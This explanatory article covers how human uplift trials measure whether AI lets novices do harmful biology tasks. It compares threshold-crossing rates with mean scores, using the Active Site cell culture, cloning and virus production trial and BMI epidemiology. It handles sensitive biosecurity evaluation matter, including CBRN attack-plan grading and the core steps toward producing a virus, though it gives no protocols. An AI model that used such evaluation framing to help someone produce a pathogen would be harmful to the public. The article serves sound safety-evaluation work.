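# Measuring whether AI lets more low-skilled people do harm: threshold-crossing rates, lower tails and uneven effects

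## Uplift trials, novices and thresholds

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Some have tested programmers and law students, and others have tested whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a weapon. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience with uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Biology was the most common subject, and seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse by an attacker.

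AI could make capable people more dangerous, for instance by helping trained scientists with a design that nobody has produced before. It could also widen participation by enabling more people to do a harmful task, even if none of them does it better than an expert already could. The European Commission describes widened participation as "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

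Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, asked in a 2026 METR post whether a novice could use AI to perform laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform." He treats help for expert teams as a separate threat that is harder to study, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. A study of expert teams would look for better work, while a study of widened participation has to count how many people can do the task without AI and how many can do it with AI.

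### How an uplift trial works

Comparing AI users with non-users does not isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups differ in other ways. People who choose to use AI may be keener, younger or better at computing, and any of those traits could explain a better result.

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers recruit one pool of people and randomly assign who gets the AI system, so participants don't choose their own group. Each group is called an arm, and the one without the AI system is the control arm. With enough participants, random assignment spreads skill, patience and prior knowledge about evenly between the arms, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the arms differ at the end, either the AI system or luck caused the difference, and statistical methods estimate how often luck alone would produce a gap that large.

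Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to the AI system causes, compared with a control arm that has only other resources, such as the internet. The size of the uplift therefore depends on what the control arm can use. Paskov and colleagues found that this varies widely. Some studies allow basic web search, while others let the control arm consult human experts. It is also harder to keep AI from the control arm than it usually is to keep a drug from the control arm of a drug trial. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests, that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after hours.

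Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means a change between one model version and the next. The word also implies a gain, although a trial may find no effect or a harmful one, so Paskov and colleagues concede that "human uplift study" is a misnomer.

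The endpoint is the outcome that researchers measure in each participant and compare between the arms. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the endpoints came from multiple-choice questions, written answers and coding problems, all completed on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked participants for written attack plans (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and had experts grade them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. A trial can also measure whether participants achieve a physical result in a laboratory. Someone may pass a written test on a technique and still be unable to carry it out, so a gain on one endpoint is weak evidence of a gain on another.

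A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, but each study sets its own limit. The on-screen study relied on self-reported backgrounds, and 47 of its 57 novices had studied science or engineering and could program. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the biology part to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not to have finished a degree in the field. These rules would have excluded a person with no scientific education, whom most people would call a novice.

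### The Active Site trial

Most hands-on laboratory studies of uplift have been tiny or short. The exception is a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest public trial on AI and novice performance in this kind of biology. It cost $1.9 million. In his METR post, Righetti, who worked on the trial, calls this comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test AI models. He sees the need for skilled staff as the main obstacle to more such trials, since this one took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

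The team recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of these novices already knew some biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet-only arm and 77 to the arm with the internet plus AI. Both arms worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

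The control arm had search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, textbooks and read-only access to discussion forums. The team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results, on the study's laptops and network. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help. The rules also forbade studying at home. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

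The AI arm had everything the control arm had, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI arm also got two new models when they came out in August, so the trial estimates the effect of access to a changing set of mid-2025 systems. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so the results are closer to what the models could contribute than to what a member of the public would have received at the time.

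The five tasks were micropipetting (accurately handling very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production the "core" tasks because together they model the essential steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk and the virus does not cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and could try as often as they liked. Each task had a numerical criterion for success and an easier one, the milestone, for partial progress.

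The assessors did not know which arm a sample came from. Participants submitted their work under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed them across arms before anyone measured them. This blinding keeps the assessors' hopes from influencing the scores. Participants could not be blinded, because they knew whether they had a chatbot, so some of the effect of AI in any such trial may come from what people expect of it.

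Before the trial began, the team registered its primary endpoint, which was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. Active Site chose this endpoint because a person who fails at any one of the tasks could not construct a virus from start to finish. The arms did not differ significantly on it. Because the team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and participants did the tasks as separate exercises, success at all three did not show that a participant could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and carry a whole project through alone.

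### Five terms in one small table

Suppose ten novices work on a task with only the internet, ten others work on it with the internet plus an AI system, and an examiner marks each person's work out of 100. Suppose also that people who score 60 or more can do the task in practice and the rest cannot. The marks in this example are invented.

| Rank within the arm | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
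|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 |
| 7 | 55 | 60 |
| 8 | 55 | 60 |
| 9 | 70 | 65 |
| 10 (strongest) | 95 | 80 |
| **Mean mark** | **46** | **46** |
| **People at 60 or above** | **2** | **5** |

The endpoint is the examiner's mark. A person who scores at least 60, the competence threshold, counts as able to do the task. The crossing rate is the share of an arm that reaches the threshold. It is 2 in 10 (20%) in the control arm, which has only the internet, and 5 in 10 (50%) in the AI arm. The risk ratio is the AI arm's crossing rate divided by the control arm's, here 2.5.

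The average treatment effect is the difference between the two means, which here is 46 minus 46, or zero. Anyone who saw only the means would conclude that the AI system did nothing, though the number of people able to do the task rose from two to five. The means are equal because people just short of the threshold gained 5 or 10 points, while the two strongest people in the AI arm did worse than the two strongest in the control arm.

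The lower tail is the part of the distribution containing the weakest performers. If we define it as the bottom three people in each arm, its average in this example is 20 with or without AI. The crossing rate still more than doubles, because the newly able people came from the middle of the group. The lower tail can also rise while the crossing rate stays the same, as it would if AI had raised each of the three weakest to 45, still too low to do the task, and changed nobody else's mark.

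In tables like this one, the same rank in the two columns belongs to two different people, so the table does not show that any particular person went from 55 to 60. Ten people per arm is also far too few to tell whether AI made a difference. If it made none and seven of the twenty people were going to pass anyway, chance alone would put five or more of them in the AI arm about one time in six.

### The claim under examination

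The claim is that widened participation shows in the crossing rate and can be missing from the average score.

Its first half is close to true by definition, since if more novices can do the task, the share of novices who can do it has risen. A study needs evidence that its threshold marks a real ability to do the harmful task and that its participants resemble the people who pose a risk. Paskov and colleagues report that misuse studies cannot recruit real attackers and instead use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives differ. They add that policy decisions "frequently hinge on rare or adversarial behaviors rather than average effects".

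The claim about averages is a matter of arithmetic, and the invented table proves that the problem can occur. How often it occurs in real trials is an empirical question, which matters because researchers do use averages. Gupta and colleagues, for example, calculate uplift by comparing the mean grades of plans that people wrote with and without the model. Their framework also includes a reliability criterion, which requires that the model's help lead to success "across users with a given frequency". This is much closer to a threshold-crossing rate.

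Forecasters treat the crossing rate as informative about danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 people, some of them specialists in biosecurity or virology and the rest "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if only 5% of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks in a repeat of the Active Site trial, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if half did. These are opinions about hypothetical results. Raising the crossing rate from 5% to 25% only about doubled the forecast, presumably because respondents think much else has to go wrong before an outbreak on that scale.

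The average still has a practical advantage. A crossing rate reduces each participant to a pass or a fail, so when few people pass, one or two lucky ones can swing the comparison, as Active Site says of its own trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, expect most studies of this kind to be too small to have any real statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. A mean score keeps the difference between a 10 and a 55, which a crossing rate discards, so it often needs fewer people to show a change. A team with forty novices may have good reason to report the mean, though it won't show how many of them could do the task.

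## Why the average score and the number of capable people can move apart

In the ten-person table, the mean stayed the same while more people became able to do the task. But it is easy to pick ten scores that show this. A fairer test starts with a whole population whose scores follow a familiar distribution and changes those scores by a simple rule.

Suppose that novices' scores on a harmful task follow a bell-shaped normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of people score between −1 and 1. If the competence threshold is 2, then 2.3% of people, or 228 in every 10,000, reach it without AI. These figures come from the assumed curve, and no trial has measured a population like this one.

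### Three ways to raise the scores

In Case A, the AI system raises everyone's score by 0.3. Anyone who would have scored at least 1.7 now reaches 2, the score needed to do the task. On a normal curve, 4.5% of people score at least 1.7, so this small improvement almost doubles the number of capable people, from 228 to 446 per 10,000.

In Case B, the AI system raises the scores of a random 5% of people by 2 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. This might happen if it supplied know-how that only one person in twenty thought to ask for. The mean rises by 0.1 (5% of 2). Of every 10,000 people, 500 get this help. About 11 of them could already do the task, 250 started below the average and still fall short, and the other 239 cross the threshold. This brings the total number of people who can do the task to 466.

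In Case C, the AI system raises everyone below the median (the middle score) to the median and doesn't change the scores of the top half. People in the bottom half start about 0.8 below the median on average, so the population mean rises by 0.4. Nobody new crosses the threshold, because the people who gained now score 0, the median, and the threshold is 2.

| | Rise in the mean | Share who cross | Able, per 10,000 | Newly able, per 10,000 |
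|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 2.3% | 228 | none |
| Case A: everyone gains 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5% | 446 | about 220 |
| Case B: a random 5% gain 2 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 466 | about 240 |
| Case C: the bottom half rises to the median | 0.4 | 2.3% | 228 | none |

The cases rank C, A, B by their means and in the reverse order by the number of newly able people.

An average can understate or overstate how many more people become able to do a task, because it doesn't show how the gains were spread. Someone who knew only the mean would naturally assume that everyone gained about the same amount. That assumption fits Case A. In Case B, a uniform gain of 0.1 would make only 60 more people per 10,000 able to do the task, a quarter of the true increase. In Case C, a uniform gain of 0.4 would add about 320 people, but the true increase is zero.

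The two measures can move apart because the mean counts equal gains equally, wherever they occur. A person who goes from −1 to 0 adds as much to the mean as a person who goes from 1 to 2, but only the second becomes able to do the task. The number of newly able people depends on how many of those below the threshold gained at least as much as they lacked, so it matters who gets the help as well as how much they get. In Case B, the mean rises by 0.1 whichever 5% of people gain 2. If they were the weakest 5% instead of a random group, none of them would reach the threshold. If they were the strongest 5%, all of them would be past it, and 500 people per 10,000 could do the task.

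If AI makes nobody worse, a rise of 0.1 in the mean on this curve is compatible with an even wider range of crossing rates, from 2.3% to about 17%. The highest rate occurs when people just below the threshold gain exactly enough to cross it, followed by those a little further below, until the average gain reaches 0.1. At that point, everyone who started above about 0.94 can do the task.

Researchers do draw conclusions about numbers of people from averages. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, and that many of those with AI matched or beat experts. It concludes that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. That may well be right, since such a large gain is hard to produce unless many people improve a lot. But the ratio alone does not establish it,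 because average accuracy could also rise if people went from very poor to middling.

Statisticians have seen results like Case B in other fields. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) warns that a treatment with a positive average effect may harm most of the people who receive it if a tiny proportion gain enormously. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) responds to the same worry by measuring the chance that a given person does better with the treatment than without it. That chance is 100% in Case A, 5% in Case B and 50% in Case C, so it doesn't track the number of newly able people either.

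AI's effect on each person is hard to estimate because each participant in a trial works either with AI or without it, so the other result is never seen. Crossing rates avoid this difficulty because they need only a count of the people who pass in each arm. However, the difference between the arms is a net figure. If AI brought 300 people over the threshold and misled 60 who would otherwise have passed, the difference would be 240.

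### The effect of a distant threshold

The threshold of 2 was arbitrary, and moving it changes how much a small gain matters. The table shows the result of Case A, a gain of 0.3 for everyone, at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Able without AI, per 10,000 | Able with AI, per 10,000 | Newly able, per 10,000 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 6,179 | 1,179 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1,587 | 2,420 | 833 | 1.5 |
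| 2 | 228 | 446 | 218 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 2.6 |

At a threshold of 3, the crossing rate rises from 0.13% to 0.35%. The same gain increases the number of people who can do an easy task by about a quarter and multiplies the number who can do a very hard one by more than two and a half.

If everyone's score rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the people who were less than 0.3 below a threshold cross it. At a threshold 2 standard deviations above the average, 218 people per 10,000 cross, slightly fewer than the 228 who were already past it. At a threshold of 3, only 21 cross, but just 13 or 14 were already past it. The number who cross grows relative to the number already past as the threshold moves further above the average, because of the slope of the normal curve.

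Let Φ(x) be the share of people who score below x without AI. With a threshold *t* and a gain *g* for everyone, the crossing rate is 1 − Φ(*t* − *g*). If only a random share *p* of people gain *g*, as in Case B, the rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − Φ(*t*)) + *p*(1 − Φ(*t* − *g*)).

The gain of 0.3 multiplies the number of capable people by more at a threshold of 3 than at a threshold of 2, but it creates ten times as many newly capable people at 2. Whether the multiple or the number of new people matters more depends on the harm. If one success would be a catastrophe, an increase from 13 capable people to 35 is alarming, while the 1,179 people who learn to do an easy task may be of no concern.

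Large gains for a few people matter more as the task gets harder. At a threshold of 2, Cases A and B produce almost the same number of capable people. At a threshold of 3, 35 people per 10,000 can do the task in Case A, where everyone gains a little, compared with 92 in Case B, where a random 5% gain a lot, even though the mean rises three times as much in Case A. The mean would therefore be a poor measure in a trial of a difficult task if there were any reason to think that AI helps a few people a great deal.

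These calculations depend on the normal curve, particularly its thin upper tail. If the number of people above a threshold instead halved each time the threshold rose by 0.3, a gain of 0.3 for everyone would double the crossing rate at every threshold. With an even heavier tail, the multiplier would shrink as the threshold rose. Nobody knows which shape describes the laboratory skill of untrained people. Under any of these curves, the effect of a shift on the number of people who cross depends on where the threshold sits, but the figure of 2.6 depends on the normal curve.

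*Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends*, which pooled 1,018 surveys, makes the same distinction. It plots the share of people with raised blood pressure against the population's mean blood pressure, which gives an S-shaped curve for each shape of distribution. If only the mean changes, the population moves along its curve. If the shape changes, the population moves to a different curve, and the share with raised blood pressure can change even if the mean doesn't. Case A is a move along one curve, and Cases B and C both involve a move to a different curve.

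### When the whole population moves together

Epidemiologists have good evidence that a population's mean can predict the share of people in its tail. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) used data from Intersalt, a blood pressure study of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. For each population, they compared the mean of a characteristic with the share of people beyond a fixed cut-off, which is a threshold-crossing rate. The cut-offs were a blood pressure of 140, a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30, 300 millilitres of alcohol a week and a fixed daily intake of sodium.

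The correlation was strongest for alcohol (0.97), followed by body mass index (0.94), blood pressure (0.85) and sodium (0.78). Squaring these figures shows that 61% to 94% of the variation between populations is associated with the mean. Rose and Day concluded that such characteristics "move up and down as a whole." Small shifts in the mean could go with large changes in the tail. *Public mental health from an international perspective* recounts Rose's finding that a difference of only 15 millilitres a week in average alcohol consumption went with a considerable difference in problem drinking.

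If AI helps all novices by a similar amount, as in Case A, the case against using the mean is much weaker. A researcher who knew the mean and the spread could work out the crossing rate, and in a small trial this might even be better than counting the people who cross the threshold. A later section calculates how many people a trial would need to detect Cases A and B.

A correlation across populations supports that view less than it seems to. Suppose Case B applies to fifty populations, but the share of people who gain 2 varies from none to 5%. The mean rises by twice that share, and the crossing rate rises by 0.48 percentage points for every percentage point of people helped. The two increases therefore have a correlation of 1, even though at least 95% of people in every population did not change.

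Penman and Johnson (2006) raised the same objection with real data in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*. Rose had compared different countries at one time and inferred how a single country would change over time, without data on such changes. Penman and Johnson studied adults in Mississippi from 1990 to 2003. Mean body mass index and the share of people with obesity were correlated at 0.93, as Rose would have expected, but the distribution had become more lopsided, with its upper end shifting more than its lower end. They also noted that the upper end of a skewed curve can stretch, raising both the mean and the number of extreme cases, while the lower end hardly moves. They cautioned that their evidence was limited to a few national and state surveys.

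Larger studies since then have partly supported both views. Razak and Corsi (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, analysed 96 surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. When median BMI rose by 1 unit, the 5th percentile rose by 0.63 and the 95th percentile by 1.57, about two and a half times as much. Each 1-unit increase in mean BMI was also associated with a 0.3-unit increase in the standard deviation.

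If we apply that last figure to Case A, so that the mean rises by 0.3 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.09, about 590 people per 10,000 cross a threshold of 2, compared with 446 if the standard deviation stays at 1. There is no reason to expect laboratory skill to spread out exactly as body weight does, but a widening this small would be easy to overlook in a report of means and would add about two thirds to the number of newly able people.

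The evidence most favourable to Rose comes from Iurilli, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index*, which used data from 2,896 studies with 187 million participants. They estimated how the share of people beyond each BMI cut-off varied with mean BMI in each region, and how much of the change in that share between 1985 and 2016 could be explained by the change in the mean. In the regions where obesity increased the most, the rising mean accounted for over three quarters of the increase.

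The change in the mean consistently accounted for a smaller share of the rise in severe obesity (a BMI of 35 or more) than of the rise in obesity (30 or more). Underweight in sub-Saharan Africa and in East and Southeast Asia fell by 20% to 80% less than expected from the rise in the mean, and Iurilli and colleagues describe the underweight tail there as "left behind". Testing uplift on a difficult task is more like measuring severe obesity than obesity, because it concerns the far end of the distribution.

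A forecaster can estimate the tail from the mean without knowing whether everyone moved, provided that the link between the two is stable and someone has measured it. A rise of 0.1 in the mean goes with 60 newly able people per 10,000 if everyone gains alike and with 240 if a random few gain a lot, and telling these cases apart requires counting the people past the threshold. Rose and Day had means and counts from 52 populations, and Iurilli and colleagues had them from thousands of surveys. Researchers on uplift have a handful of trials, which use different tasks, novices and control arms.

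In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the control arm and 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture. If success depended on a single, normally distributed laboratory skill, a uniform gain of about 0.36 standard deviations would produce that difference. In the control arm, 6.6% succeeded at the three core tasks together. By this rough estimate, the same gain would have raised the AI arm's rate to about 12.5%, or nine or ten people out of 77, but only four succeeded.

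This is a loose test. The cell culture difference fell just short of statistical significance, and with so few successes, luck could explain much of the shortfall. Uneven help from the models is another plausible explanation. Hong and colleagues report that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Doing better on one task will not get a person through a sequence of tasks if the AI system gives poor help with the next one. The assumption that a whole population shifts together on one scale fits body weight better than a project made up of several different tasks.

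### Which outcome to average

A crossing rate is itself an average, so contrasting averages with crossing rates is slightly misleading. The dispute is over which outcome to average. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines the average treatment effect without requiring the outcome to be a score, and then turns to yes-or-no outcomes. If each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0, the mean is the share of people who passed. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people passed in one group, an average of 0.052, and 5 of 76 passed in the other, an average of 0.066. The difference of −1.4 percentage points is an average treatment effect.

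The choice of outcome can change which group appears to do better. In that trial, slightly more people in the control arm completed all three core tasks, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm completed each one. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them. Someone interested in finished viruses and someone interested in progress towards them could therefore draw different conclusions from averages in the same trial.

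The mean score can mislead because it depends on the scale. It treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, an assumption that examiners' marks rarely justify. Suppose that four people without AI score 2, 2, 8 and 8, and four people with AI score 4, 4, 7 and 7. The means are 5 and 5.5, so AI appears to improve performance. Now suppose that another examiner ranks the work identically but gives marks that are the squares of the first examiner's. The means become 34 and 32.5, so AI appears to worsen performance. If the pass mark is 8 on the first scale and 64 on the second, two of the four people without AI pass on either scale, and none of those with AI do.

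The crossing rate depends only on the order of the scores and the position of the threshold, so it is robust to an examiner's scoring habits but sensitive to where the threshold is set. If the threshold in Case C had been at the median, the crossing rate would have risen from 50% to 100%, the largest increase of the three cases, and Case C would not be an example of a misleading mean. One way to avoid relying on a single threshold is to compare the arms at each rank, using what statisticians call quantile treatment effects.

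Developers mostly describe the danger as something a person either can or cannot do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold, at which AI would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But decisions about such thresholds often rest on mean scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expert uplift trials, using raw scores for written protocols, gave uplift ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the ratio of 2 that the company had set in advance.

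When the mean score doubles, the number of capable people can change by very different amounts. Suppose that everyone in the control arm scores 20 out of 100 and that a usable protocol needs 80. The mean doubles to 40 if everyone in the AI arm scores 40, but then nobody has a usable protocol. It also doubles if a quarter of them score 100 and the rest stay at 20, and then a quarter have one. Anthropic's trials also recorded critical errors, which Claude Opus 4.6 made more often than its predecessor. Counting protocols without critical errors would match the wording of the threshold more closely than the raw score does, since one such error can presumably ruin a protocol that earns most of the marks.

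Some average scores come close to a crossing rate. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts graded the accuracy of each stage of an attack plan on an 11-point scale and also estimated, from 0% to 100%, the chance that the whole plan would succeed in delivering the weapon. The average accuracy grade has all the problems of Cases B and C, but the average estimated chance of success is a forecast of the share of plans that would work, and is as good as the experts' judgement.

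This holds only if the estimate covers the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two stages, and half the participants are certain to succeed at the first and fail at the second, while the other half are certain to do the reverse. The average chance of success is 50% at each stage, but no one can complete the plan. If instead half the participants are certain to succeed at both stages and the rest are certain to fail at both, the averages are still 50%, but half the participants can complete the plan. A study that reports only the average for each stage cannot distinguish these two cases.

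## Choosing the population and the threshold

A crossing rate is the share of participants who reach the threshold, so it depends on whom researchers recruit and what they count as success. A team that recruits biology undergraduates and asks for one correct step will report a much higher rate than a team that recruits passers-by and asks for a finished virus, even if both use the same AI system.

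### Who counts as a novice

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. The participants in an uplift trial should resemble those people, because they stand in for them.

Developers describe low-skilled people only briefly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels of capability at which the company's models require extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. The wording dates from April 2025 and may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used it to classify its newest model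 in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a minimum of training, while the Active Site trial set a maximum of two weeks' hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, a method of measuring genetic material. A humanities student who has never studied science would qualify only for the trial, and a biology graduate who spent a summer in a laboratory would qualify only under OpenAI's definition. Half of the trial's participants came from biological fields, 32% from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. OpenAI's novices would therefore probably have a higher crossing rate than the trial's participants.

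The participants also scored higher than the general public on non-verbal reasoning. At the end of the trial, 127 of them took a test on which the average person scores 100, and they averaged about 115, higher than roughly five people in six. Hong and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation on this test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. If that relationship held for people with average scores, about 36% of them would have succeeded with only the internet, compared with the 55% of the control arm who did. This is a rough extrapolation, since few participants scored as low as 100, but it suggests that a two-week limit on experience leaves a lot about the population unspecified.

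Motivation is harder to match. Participants received hourly pay even if they failed every task, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. A person planning an attack might be far more persistent, or might lose interest after a week. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the team counted them as not completing the tasks. Excluding them raises the control arm's rate for the three core tasks from 6.6% to 7.8%, and for cell culture from 55% to 63%.

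The second set of figures may not give the rates for determined people, because access to AI may affect who stays. If a chatbot keeps discouraged people coming back, the AI arm will retain some weak participants who would have left the control arm, and comparing only those who stayed will make AI look less helpful than it was. A team that wants determined participants should select them before random assignment, for instance by requiring everyone to finish a dull trial week first.

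Participants in the trial had 156 hours of laboratory time, about four weeks of full-time work, while an attacker might spend a year. They could not ask an expert for advice, which an attacker with a plausible cover story might do. They did not have to pay for equipment or materials, although they did have to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The extra time and advice would tend to make an attacker more successful than a participant, while having to find the money and materials would tend to make an attacker less successful, and the trial cannot show which effect is larger.

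Participants' practice with AI matters too. Despite the initial training, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined photographs of struggling cell cultures. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Righetti writes in his METR post that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, so trials like this one might underestimate what the models could contribute.

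People will also get more practice with AI, so even with the same two-week rule, a trial in 2027 could find a higher crossing rate because the models were better or because the participants were better at using them. Either would mean that more novices could do the task, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much of the increase comes from the model. Adding a third arm that uses an older model would separate the two effects. Righetti, who would like to see such trials every six months, points out that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. The team would still have to recruit more people for the third arm or make each arm smaller.

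### What counts as being able to do it

A threshold can require one step or a series of steps. The differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report imply that 42 of the 76 people in the control arm succeeded at cell culture (55%), 14 at molecular cloning (18%) and 9 at virus production (12%). Only 5 (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

If success at one task had nothing to do with success at another, the share of people completing all three would be the product of the three rates, which is 1.2%, or about one person. The true number was higher because the same people tended to do well at several tasks, and because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. It could not have been higher than nine, the number who succeeded at the hardest task. In general, the rate for a chain of tasks lies between the product of the separate rates and the lowest of them, unless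 people who are good at one task tend to be bad at another.

The team expected a much higher rate. Its plan assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. Multiplying these gives 13%. The team also assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production, which raises the share who succeed at both from 22% to 32%. Multiplying that by 58.5% gives 18.8%. Cell culture turned out slightly easier than planned, but cloning and virus production were far harder. Because the rates multiply, the shortfalls on those two tasks cut success on the whole chain to about a third of the planned rate.

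Measured uplift also depends on whether a trial tests single tasks or a chain of them. Suppose that half the novices succeed at each of three unrelated tasks and that AI raises this to 60%. The risk ratio for each task is 1.2, but the crossing rate for the chain of all three rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, a risk ratio of 1.7. If AI instead raises success at two of the tasks to 60% but lowers it at the third from 50% to 35%, the crossing rate for the chain is 12.6%, almost the same as without AI. Reporting both the single tasks and the chain would show that AI helped with two tasks but let almost no additional novices finish all three.

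Requiring one person to complete the whole chain of three tasks is a sensible threshold for a lone attacker but too strict for a group that can divide the work. In the control arm, nine people succeeded at cloning but not at all three tasks, and four succeeded at virus production but not at all three. Any of the nine could have teamed up with any of the four, and together they would have had all the skills the trial tested.

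The number of successes required also matters, because the trial allowed unlimited attempts. Someone with a 10% chance of success at each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding on three given attempts in a row. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success. Reliability matters more if each failure costs money or attracts attention, and the company threshold quoted earlier, at which a non-expert could "reliably" make and use a weapon, seems to require repeated success. The cell culture task required some repeated success, since participants had to move growing cells to fresh containers three times in a row and keep enough of them alive each time. In the control arm, 49 people managed this once and 42 managed it all three times.

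Every trial also sets a time limit. Half the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half the control arm by about day 45. If the trial had stopped after five weeks, more than half of the AI arm but less than half of the control arm would have counted as able. After eight weeks, more than half of both arms did. If people had unlimited patience, an AI system that only sped them up would not increase the number who could succeed. Most people have limited patience, so a faster route probably does increase it.

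Researchers can set an absolute standard, such as a pipetting error of no more than 5%, or require novices to match experts. The expert standard is easy to explain, but it depends on which experts take part and how well they do. A novice may fall far short of an expert and still be able to cause harm, or may match the experts on a task that the experts also fail. An absolute standard based on what the task requires is better for counting people who can do a harmful task, provided that researchers can work out those requirements.

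### When a team changes its criteria

Active Site learned how hard it is to set an absolute standard in advance. Participants in its pipetting task diluted a dye to a series of 15 strengths. To succeed, they had to keep both their average error and the variation between repeated samples to 5% or less at every strength, and they could not start the other tasks until they did. Few succeeded at first. On the second day, the team added a looser 10% criterion for moving on to cell culture and cloning, and it let anyone who had not met that criterion by day 10 move on anyway.

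Without this change, some people would have spent much of their eight weeks failing to dilute dye, and the primary endpoint would partly have measured pipetting. The risk was that people would start the harder tasks without a skill they needed and fail for that reason. The team kept 5% as the criterion for success at pipetting, and about 80% of participants eventually met it. The looser criterion only affected who could continue, so it did not relax the standard for success at any task.

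Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, the team also cut the amount of DNA participants had to produce to a fifth, because the kits it supplied could not yield the original amount. Nobody had any results yet, so the results were unlikely to have influenced the decision.

After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the criterion for successful virus production from 100 billion to 20 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre. They explain that participants had received only small amounts of the DNA they needed, which limited how much virus they could make, and that the new figure matched what the staff could achieve. Under the old criterion, a participant who worked as well as trained staff could have counted as a failure.

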